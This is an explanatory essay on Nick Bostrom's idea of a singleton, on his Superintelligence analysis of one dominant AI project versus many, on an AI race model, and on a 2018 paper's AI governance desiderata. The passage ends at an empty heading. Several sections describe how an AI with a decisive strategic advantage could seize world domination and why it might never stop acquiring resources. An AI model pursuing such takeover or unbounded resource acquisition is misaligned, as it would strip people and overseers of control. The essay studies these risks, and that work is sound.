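# Nick Bostrom on world order and AI governance, from "What is a Singleton?" to the policy desiderata

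## What is a singleton, and why did Bostrom expect one?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. Much of his work concerns existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and superintelligence (general intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability). Both subjects raise the political question of whether intelligent life from Earth will remain under many independent powers, as it is today, or end up under one. Bostrom calls the second outcome a "singleton". He defined the term in a short note dated 2005, used it again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and wrote about AI governance in a later paper with two FHI colleagues, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn.

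### From a mailing list to a definition

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by November 1998, when he was in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a post to the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition and might finish a paper over Christmas. He was sure, though, that a singleton did not need a single mind and could contain any number of independent ones. The idea had "more to do with global efficiency", so a future in which colonists squandered resources racing each other to the stars would not count. He left open what goal the world would pursue efficiently, but one possible goal was to let people do as they liked without coercion.

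Within the week a fellow member, Peter McCluskey, objected that this was a "noncoercive world government", and that the two halves of the phrase were hard to reconcile. Bostrom (1998) replied with an example in a second message under the same heading. If people lived as uploads, human minds copied onto computers, the singleton could arrange their world so that nobody was physically able to injure anyone else, steal, or forcibly stop a group from forming its own community, and no official would ever have to give an order.

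An appendix to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines a singleton in one line as a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organization. Bostrom developed the idea in a seven-page paper, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which a philosophy journal printed in 2006. In its first footnote, he traces the paper to informal remarks from 2002 but doesn't specify which ones.

The name comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition no longer mentions efficiency, but efficiency follows from it because, according to Bostrom,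 all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem arises when separate agents, each acting sensibly for itself, reach a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have agreed on.

A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, or an upload that had enhanced itself enough to dominate the world. Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced culture comes to hold the same basic values, and the values and their adherents together make up the "agency". In the other, a moral code spreads because its followers must favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can detect cheats, holdouts do better by joining. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if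 the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated action across all of society.

A government of the whole Earth might not be a singleton. If there were independent space colonies or aliens within reach, they would be rivals at the top level, which the definition rules out. (Singletons too far apart to affect each other can coexist.) A singleton also doesn't have to be centralized in daily life. Elected representatives might run it on behalf of people with quite different aims, as in a liberal democracy. Or a machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly notice it.

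*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post by Technically Exists, disputes that a single top-level agency would have the first of the two powers, the ability to prevent any threats. Some threats may be inevitable, meaning that an agency may delay them but cannot survive them. Read literally, "any threats" does seem to rule out every agency that physics will eventually destroy. A weaker reading, which requires only that a singleton can defeat any challenger, is enough for Bostrom's purposes. He may well have meant no more than that, since later in the same note he says only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

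### Four problems for a divided world

Bostrom argues that it matters whether the top level has one agency or several, because a world of independent powers may be unable to solve four coordination problems.

The most familiar coordination problem is the arms race. Each state arms because its neighbours might, all of them bear the expense even if no war comes, and a war with sufficiently destructive weapons may destroy them all. Bostrom is thinking of future nanotechnology, which would build machines with atomic precision. In *Existential Risks* he had pointed out that national bans on a dangerous technology add little safety if a few less scrupulous states keep developing it, and that strategic bargaining may make it impossible to buy off every holdout even when everyone would gain. He even defended a pre-emptive strike on a holdout in extreme cases, an idea related to what he later called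 conditional stabilization.

The second problem is a race to colonize space, for which Bostrom relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines "seeds", ships that land at stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. The ships move at a good fraction of the speed of light, so ownership of an unclaimed star is hard to enforce against them, and the first to land takes it. Colonists have different values and are free to act on them.

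Let G be the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver alive at a distance *x* after a time *T*. It equals the number the colony can launch, divided by the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G stayed above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists could give up part of that surplus for speed, pull ahead to become the new front, and still leave enough descendants to carry on. The front therefore comes to consist of the colonists with the highest average speed, *x*/*T*, that keeps G at 1 or more. When that requirement is what limits their speed, G is exactly 1. A colony at the front grows enormously and turns its growth into ships, and on average one of them founds a new colony. By Hanson's rate of exchange, a trillion plain seeds are equivalent to a million that are twice as penetrating.

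Bostrom writes that Hanson's model predicts a burnt-up commons in the absence of a singleton. This is a little too strong, because Hanson says his assumptions are not the only reasonable ones, and his model leaves large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the wave, so the waste is far from total. *Space races*, a later FHI paper, adds that Hanson's ships make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas settlement over long distances takes few generations and competitive pressure may lead to different strategies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. This is close to Bostrom's point, except that Hanson treats coordination as a matter of degree, while a singleton either exists or does not.

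The third problem is extreme inequality. One state, group or person could gain a decisive technological lead, perhaps through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. Bostrom notes in a parenthesis that the winner might become a singleton, but he claims that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is a weaker case for a singleton than the other three, since it offers one kind of singleton as the remedy for another.

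Bostrom discusses the last problem, harmful evolution, most fully. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing good results because it has produced minds, knowledge and prosperity so far. He describes two futures in which it does not. In the first, uploaded minds find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialist modules than to do these things themselves. Those who keep a whole mind lose out, leaving an extremely sophisticated economy with nobody conscious in it. In the second, minds stay conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because constant drudgery earns more.

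Fast reproduction makes both futures less far-fetched than they sound. Average income has long been rising because the economy has grown faster than the population. Human populations grow slowly because children take years to mature and many couples want fewer than they could support. An upload can copy itself immediately, so the number of uploads could double in days. No economy could grow that fast, and average income would fall toward subsistence, where spending time on anything unproductive is a disadvantage.

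To protect those who value such things, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, he prefers changing incentives to preventing ruthless competitors from ever arising. Prevention might require a frozen society that forbids all experiment, and some people alive today would already count as such competitors. Incentives could be changed by, for instance, taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic agents. But a country that holds back its most productive members falls behind countries that do not, and selection starts again among countries. Only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, can keep the policy going indefinitely. In space it would also have to enforce its laws over cosmic distances. Bostrom suggests building obedience to those laws into the goals of every colonist it sends out, and of their offspring, or postponing expansion until it can.

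Bostrom argues that if the default course of evolution is bad, only a singleton can avert it, but he says we have no strong reason to believe either that it is bad or that it isn't. The argument also depends on how large a competitive edge pure expansion gives. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares imagined "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with rich and happy lives, with "Locusts", who only expand. If the Locusts would be only barely faster, the Eudaimonians would keep a large share of the universe without anyone governing it.

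*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Assadi from the Center for the Governance of AI, names two other possible ways out besides world government. The first is that independent parties may coordinate without a ruler. In an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s when they drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot a day and policed the scheme themselves. The second is that defence may become so much easier than attack that a community can ignore its competitors. Bostrom has a partial answer to the second. A eudaemonic community might defend itself successfully while others take everything outside its borders, and he regards that lost opportunity as a disaster in itself. Coordination like that of the fishers is harder for him to answer, unless he counts it as a small singleton.

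### No abroad

Bostrom writes that a singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and that if one goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A country that adopts a ruinous economic system today may lose ground to its competitors. Neighbours may invade, some of the population may leave, foreign inventions may reach it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton would face no such outside influences. *Existential Risks* had already listed a repressive global regime among the disasters, and Bostrom explained there how a small group might found one by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals.

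Bostrom also warns that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy. Whether the inefficiency outweighs the gains from coordination depends on the singleton's structure and on how bad the coordination problems are. He adds that creating a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, could be very dangerous, and that trying to prevent one could be too.

A singleton's benefits and its worst dangers both come from its lack of rivals. It can tax the ruthless or become a tyranny without being overtaken. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself, but that helps only as long as the singleton permits it. In 2004 he named permanent worldwide oppression as a risk that a singleton might increase, and treated what to promote at present as a separate question.

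### How likely is one?

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question in 2002. He still did in 2005, but said he thought it was "more likely true than not". He gives no date or more precise probability, and "eventually" could mean a very long time.

Bostrom starts with a historical trend that he takes from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and now there are regional alliances and international institutions above those. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

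Assadi accepts that the trend exists, in the history of life as well as in politics, but observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that all history is a history of competing entities. Even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time that remains for life on Earth. A trend toward fewer and larger units is also just as compatible with stopping at two or three. Earlier units merged largely out of fear of an outside rival, and the last merger would have no such rival to motivate it. Bostrom himself opens his 2004 paper by warning that a long record of evolutionary progress does not guarantee more of the same. He later describes a singleton as the logical culmination of political integration if the trend continues. That condition makes the two statements consistent, but it also leaves the trend as rather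 weak evidence for a singleton.

Bostrom suggests that surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI might help bring about a singleton, though he concedes that widespread cryptography would work against the more centralized kinds. He also sees a shorter route, in which one agency makes a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses its lead to stop others from catching up. *Superintelligence* calls a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and a comparable jump could take a country from 15 percent to about 95 percent. But several countries may accelerate at nearly the same time, and influence doesn't depend only on wealth. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, yet nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth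 of South Korea's influence.

Finally, people may come to want a singleton. If the coordination problems are real and grow more visible, support could build slowly, or quickly after a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But both fall far short of his definition of a singleton, so the precedent is also evidence against expecting one. He allows that enlightened resistance might prevent a singleton if the singleton's costs outweigh its benefits.

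None of these grounds is strong alone. The hypothesis rises above even odds partly because they offer separate routes to the same outcome, and partly because that outcome is so broad. In 2004 Bostrom listed a stable alliance of leading powers among the possible singletons. Assadi treats world government and strong multilateral coordination as separate categories but admits that the boundary is fuzzy, since it is unclear whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Outcomes in either category can often count as singletons in Bostrom's sense. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses an even looser definition, requiring only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

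Lasting rivalry between great powers would refute the hypothesis, as would scattered independent space colonies or extinction before a singleton formed. (In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, although some disasters on his list are themselves singletons.) But knowing only that the hypothesis was true would not be enough to predict whether the singleton would be a dictatorship, a parliament or a widely shared moral code. The second power in the definition, control over matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory, should narrow the possibilities, but Bostrom applies it loosely. A moral code meets his definition only if its followers can levy taxes and allocate territory, and such a code is close to being a government.

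## How did Superintelligence compare one dominant power with many?

In 2005 Bostrom thought a breakthrough in AI was one of several ways a singleton might form. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he examines that possibility closely. Chapter 5 is about whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. In chapter 11 he supposes that none does, and in chapter 14 he considers how much competitors should cooperate before anyone knows the outcome.

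### Can one project pull ahead?

Whether one power comes to dominate depends largely on what Bostrom calls the takeoff, a machine's rise from roughly human ability to an intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. To estimate the speed, he divides the effort that goes into improving the system ("optimization power") by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). He thinks recalcitrance could well be low near human level. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but thousands of times faster, could read the Library of Congress in weeks, and its owners could buy more computers to run it on.

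The effort should also grow. At first it comes from people, but after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine contributes more than everyone else together. He illustrates this with a small model in which *I* is the system's intelligence, *c* is a constant effort from outside, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so each improvement makes the next easier. Before the system can help, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and *I* doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, which Bostrom sets equal to *I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. From the crossover, where *I* = *c*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18.

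This result depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to *I*, a self-improving system would improve only at a constant rate. Bostrom admits that nobody knows how recalcitrance would actually change, but he considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

To judge how far apart rival projects might be, he looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

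| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
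| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom therefore thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would undergo a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would undergo a slow one together. A moderate takeoff could have either result. He gives no percentages, but he says that whoever controls the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Six contests between the same two states are weak evidence, and all of them involved heavy hardware. Bostrom suggests that mathematics may be a closer parallel to AI. British government cryptographers knew two key ideas of modern encryption by the early 1970s, and academics rediscovered them in 1976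 and 1978.

Even two overlapping takeoffs might leave one winner. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to the end, and one project starts six months before the other. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower reaches its crossover only in month 15, by which time the leader could have shut it down. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion page for an online reading group on the book, that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast. If so, the leader pulls ahead mainly in the last three months of its takeoff.

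Rivals can narrow a leader's advantage by copying its work. Bostrom argues that a follower too far behind may be unable to use what it copies, and that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. But he concedes in an endnote that an AI is software, so a thief could carry it off on a memory stick.

### What a winner would do with the lead

A power with a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The government instead proposed the milder Baruch plan in 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and no great power could have vetoed sanctions. Stalin refused because he expected to be outvoted. Bostrom says only that America may have had a decisive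 advantage. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted that it did, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

Bostrom lists several things that keep human groups from trying to seize power, and argues that an AI might lack all of them. People usually value a second fortune less than the first, so they don't risk everything to double what they have. They follow moral prohibitions, stop when they have enough, or are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. An AI that is a single agent doesn't have this problem, and nothing guarantees that it would ever stop wanting more resources.

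The last restraint is the expense and harm of taking control, and it weakens for humans too as their technological lead grows. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anybody. If it meant to replace national rivalry with a fair and representative world government, he sees no clear moral objection. This concedes more to unilateral action than it may seem, because everyone else would have to trust that country's intentions.

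### A world of many machines

In a multipolar scenario, several powerful agents coexist and none takes over. Bostrom takes his economic model of such a world largely from Hanson. It assumes that regulation is light, property is secure and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly. He chose it because standard economics can analyze it, and he does not say that it is the most likely case.

If machines can do nearly every job and owners can copy them at will, wages fall to what a machine costs to run, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Bostrom compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. *Superintelligence 17*, another page from the reading group, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to go on complementing human labour. It makes the good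 counterargument that once a machine can do everything a worker can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the worker more than the machine costs.

People, unlike horses, can own capital, which has long received about 30 percent of world income. In this scenario capital would receive nearly all of a vastly larger total, so even a small shareholder could become rich. But many people own nothing, and in Denmark and Sweden 30 percent of the population report debts greater than their assets. Governments could support people without capital. A pension of $90,000 for each of seven billion people would have cost ten times world output when Bostrom wrote, but would cost only about 3 percent of output after two more centuries of growth at the twentieth century's rate. An intelligence explosion might produce that growth much sooner.

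The number of people to support might not stay at seven billion. Software can multiply until it has used up all the available hardware, and income per head then falls toward subsistence, as Bostrom had already argued in 2004. *Superintelligence* adds property to the argument by imagining clans that each keep their own wealth. Clans that multiply without limit end up poor, while those whose numbers grow more slowly than their capital get richer. If the poor clans can draw on the wealth of the others, everyone drifts toward subsistence. If they cannot, prudent humans may keep their fortunes, although machines that are better at investing would own an ever larger share of total wealth.

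The assumption that human property would stay secure is a strong one. Bostrom cites Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, who considers ordinary humans living beside digital minds that run a thousand times faster. During fifty years of human life, the digital world would go through 50,000 years of its own politics, and the digital minds would have to respect human property throughout.

The machine workers, if they are conscious, could have short lives. An employer might find it cheaper to delete a tired worker each evening and start a rested copy the next morning than to let it sleep. Bostrom does not claim that such workers would be miserable. They might enjoy their work, or they might not be conscious at all.

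### How many could become one

A multipolar world might not last. Suppose two projects finish the first takeoff a few days apart, too close for either to win. Research would then move thousands or millions of times faster, so the next breakthrough, perhaps a move from emulated human brains to a better kind of AI, might take only hours. A lead of a few days would now be enough to win. Bostrom acknowledges that this advantage would disappear if spying and copying sped up as much as research.

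Deterrence could also weaken, because an attacker whose population has backup copies could lose nine-tenths of it and restore the rest from the backups. Organizations could grow much larger than today if all their members shared one goal. Shulman describes a state that staffs its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one loyal mind and replaces each copy before its views can drift. The state could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

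The more peaceful route is a treaty. Independent powers would gain a great deal by avoiding wars and sharing out space in an orderly way. But compliance would be hard to check, because a digital weapons programme leaves little for inspectors to find. Even lie detectors can fail if a leader orders the cheating and then has the memory erased. The treaty also needs an enforcer, and an agency strong enough to punish its most powerful signatories would in effect be a singleton, though superintelligent founders might design a more trustworthy agency than people could. The parties must also agree on how to divide the gains. An agent that moves first and can bind itself irrevocably could demand 99 percent and leave the others to choose between 1 percent and nothing. Bostrom thinks hard bargaining would affect the terms more than the timing, so a singleton might follow almost at once. If talks fail,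 either one side wins or the conflict never ends.

Bostrom concludes that having many powers would not make the outcome good, even if the arrangement were stable. Each power would still have to make its own AI do as intended, and would also have to deal with rivals. Elsewhere in the book he calls it "very doubtful" that a multipolar outcome is desirable, and allows that a more dangerous takeoff might be worth accepting for a better chance of a singleton. But he does not treat singletons as safe, since everything would then depend on the values of one agent.

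Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, was more hopeful about a world with many AIs. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, transcribed by a member of Grace's reading group, he proposed a large population of AIs and humans under a common constitution. The AIs could police each other, which people would be too slow to do. This would protect against a single bad AI in a way that a singleton cannot. The proposal works only if most of the AIs want to uphold a constitution that also protects humans, and Bostrom says a multipolar world does not solve the problem of getting AIs to want such things.

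### Sharing the prize

In chapter 14 Bostrom argues for collaboration before the takeoff. It would reduce haste, leave more time for safety, let projects share what they learn about controlling AI, and make war between them less likely. He also expects it to spread the benefits more widely, which he thinks is fair because a project that builds superintelligence endangers everybody. He argues that sharing is in people's self-interest too, since there is more than one galaxy for every person alive, and most people would rather be sure of getting one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a billion.

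Bostrom proposes a norm, the common good principle, rather than an immediate joint project. Starting a project early has the advantage that nobody yet knows who will win, but a formal programme might speed up AI before anyone can control it. Under the principle, nobody should build superintelligence except to benefit all of humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply this by promising to share out any annual profit above, say, a trillion dollars. The promise costs almost nothing now because almost no firm expects to earn that much, so signing it is weak evidence of what a firm would do if it did.

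Collaboration before a takeoff can leave the world less unified afterward. If nobody cooperates and the takeoff is fast, the winner probably forms a singleton, which Bostrom counts as an extremely collaborative order. Partners who cooperate beforehand could decide to keep the world divided, though he expects them to do so mostly when division looks harmless.

### A model of the race

The argument about haste rests on a model that Bostrom built with two FHI colleagues. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for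 everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same *s*, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *dse*/*µ*. But in the one case out of *n* where it would have won anyway, the cut adds *d* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. In either case, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

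With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The paper's formulas give these risks for other cases with *µ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
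| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger *µ*, because cutting corners then helps less relative to capability. Knowledge is dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take chances. In the book, Bostrom says that each increase in information makes the race worse and that more competitors always mean more risk. The paper includes exceptions to both claims. When enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability (see the last two rows). And if teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large, extra teams reduce the risk, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

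In a review of the book, Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, called it clearer and more rigorous than earlier work (Brundage 2015). In comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, also from the reading group, though, he doubted that such a simple model fits real competition in AI. The model assumes that safety slows a team down, but customers may prefer careful companies, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that has to work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. He also noted that a secret international project makes sense mainly if progress is sudden, and much less if it is slow and difficult. One member of the group replied that policy should concentrate on the cases where incentives don't help. That is a fair reason to study the model, but its percentages are not forecasts.

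### How large a lead is enough?

Hanson is probably the best-known critic of the idea that one project will pull ahead. In a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations that teams copy and trade, so no team gets far in front. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in Grace's reading group that if a project with a billion dollars became 10,000 times more productive, it would still have only a modest share of world output. That would be $10 trillion, about a sixth of the $60 trillion world economy Bostrom cites. A thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's armed forces.

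Another participant objected that a project needn't outproduce the world to dominate it, because it could overpower a few armies or steal. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize a rich AI company's assets than that the company would rob the world and go unpunished. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress, especially if it came as a surprise, would give someone a decisive advantage, so the two disagree mostly about takeoff speed.

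Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that a gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner, because a fixed lead in time covers more technology as progress speeds up. The same year he joined the old reading-group thread, where others were debating how a few hundred Spaniards had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Critics pointed out that disease and local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and might rise as the adviser to one side in a human war. If so, output is a poor measure of power, though the AI would still need a large advantage in strategy or persuasion.

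The satellite race offers a numerical example of Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoff. The Soviet Union and the United States launched their first satellites about four months apart. If AI research doubled in speed, a four-month lead would cover as much progress as eight months had before. But the leader would gain only if its rivals' research and copying did not speed up even more.

Bostrom's equation gives a rough idea of how far along such a project would be. In his model, the total effort behind a system has doubled by the time it reaches the crossover. A project whose progress had doubled in speed entirely because of AI would therefore be at the crossover if recalcitrance had stayed the same, and might already have passed it if recalcitrance had risen.

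## What should AI governance achieve, according to the 2018 paper?

The common good principle in *Superintelligence* is about who should benefit from the technology. It doesn't address what governments, companies and international bodies should be able to do while the technology is being developed. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) take up that question in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they drafted in 2016 and brought close to its final form in 2018.

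The 2018 paper assumes without argument that superintelligence will arrive this century. Cheap machines would then do almost all the work humans do now, including research, and economic growth would plausibly speed up by several orders of magnitude. The paper suggests that readers who reject these assumptions can treat it as an intellectual exercise.

### Arguing for a direction

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are today. They don't defend a political philosophy and work out what it implies for AI policy, as *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) does with power-sharing liberalism. They also don't assume several philosophies in turn and compare the results.

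The 2018 paper uses a vector field as a metaphor for how superintelligence should change people's political and moral positions, without trying to measure anything. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political and moral positions, and each arrow shows which way the special circumstances of superintelligence, *Y*, should push someone who starts there. For example, someone who now gives economic equality an emphasis *X* should give it an emphasis *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) in those circumstances. In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount to *X*, so a socialist and a libertarian would both move the same distance toward equality and still disagree about how much of it they want. Or *f* might change what the objective means, because some kinds of inequality would stop mattering and others would matter more.

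The approach is useful only if *f* is fairly simple. If *Y* affected each ideology in its own way, *f* would be just a "lookup table" with a separate entry for every ideology. Analysts would have to go back to defending one philosophy or working through them one by one. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes this to mean that the paper makes sense only if facts matter separately from values. A commenter there put it better, saying that facts have to matter in a *shared* way. If one person cares about consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same facts may bear on their views for reasons that hardly overlap.

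Even a shared pattern can be bad advice. If *Y* gave *A* a stronger reason to harm *B*, and *B* a stronger reason to harm *A*, "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" would describe both cases, but nobody would want everyone to follow it. The paper excludes such advice in footnote 16 with what it calls a universalizability criterion. As a result, it contains little for a government that only wants to know how to win.

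### The twelve desiderata

The method yields twelve desiderata, properties that a good policy or governance arrangement should have.

| Heading | Desideratum | Circumstance that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress: reach safe superintelligence eventually, and spread its benefits soon | AI could raise the ceiling on growth very far, very fast |
| Efficiency | AI safety: affordable techniques for making AI behave as intended, and conditions that encourage caution | AI could cause destruction, including human extinction |
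| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization: drastic measures in time, if catastrophe would otherwise follow | Global coordination could fail catastrophically |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence: limited losses from chaos and conflict | Change could outrun institutions |
| Allocation | Universal benefit: a share for everyone exposed to the risk | Developers impose risk on people who never agreed to it |
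| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity: resources for many values that cost little to satisfy | Enormous wealth |
| Allocation | Continuity: enough order for people to make bargains now, and no needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power | Fortunes could shift drastically, and nobody yet knows who will gain |
| Population | Mind crime prevention: little or no mistreatment of sentient digital minds | Digital minds may have interests that people overlook |
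| Population | Population policy: coordinated decisions about creating new beings | Digital populations could grow extremely fast |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | The problems are new, deep and technical |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness, or the ability to slow AI down | Events could move faster than treaties |
| Process | Adaptability of rules and norms | AI could undermine principles such as consent |

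The LessWrong post points out that the desiderata on allocation and process would suit any technological revolution, including the industrial one. Mind crime, however, would not have been a concern then. A suffering program has no face or voice, may run unseen inside a processor, and could be copied cheaply millions of times.

### Stabilizing the world if necessary

The argument for conditional stabilization starts from the premise that superintelligence could make coordination failures deadlier. It might lead to the discovery of a doomsday weapon that is cheap and easy to build, and stopping every possible builder could require extreme surveillance and restraint. Developers might neglect safety in order to finish first. Countries might drop their protections for digital workers because those that kept them would lose business. Another such failure is the harmful evolution that Bostrom described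 in 2004.

If such failures are more likely than in ordinary politics, the ability to prevent them is worth more. Some of the preparation the authors recommend is modest: policymakers can practise on the coordination problems they already have, and scholars can study possible forms of world government. The desideratum itself is more demanding. If catastrophe would follow without drastic measures, someone has to take those measures in time. This "might mean", Bostrom and colleagues write, that some actor or actors need a feasible way to do one of three things:

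- establish a singleton;
- set up intensive global surveillance;
- strictly suppress the spread of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

The singleton appears here in the paper, with a footnote quoting Bostrom's old definition. It is one of three possible means, each to be used only if a catastrophe threatens, and the authors don't rank them.

But the condition covers only the use of drastic power. The power has to exist beforehand, since nobody can build a worldwide surveillance system in the week after someone invents the weapon. Bostrom and his co-authors accept this when they suggest that it could make sense to prefer paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, for use "if necessary". An actor with that advantage could form a singleton without waiting for an emergency. The other two options, surveillance and suppression, are also less distinct from a singleton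 than they look, because neither works reliably without an enforcer that no state can defy. Like the treaty enforcer in *Superintelligence*, that enforcer would come close to being a singleton itself.

The paper also leaves open who would decide that the condition holds. That decision rests on a guess about what would happen without intervention. Underestimating the danger could end humanity, while overestimating it could bring needless worldwide surveillance. The LessWrong post's author, who otherwise found the paper reasonable, thought global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it" and wanted more detail about what it might involve. Bostrom wrote more about such measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

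### Paying people for a risk they did not choose

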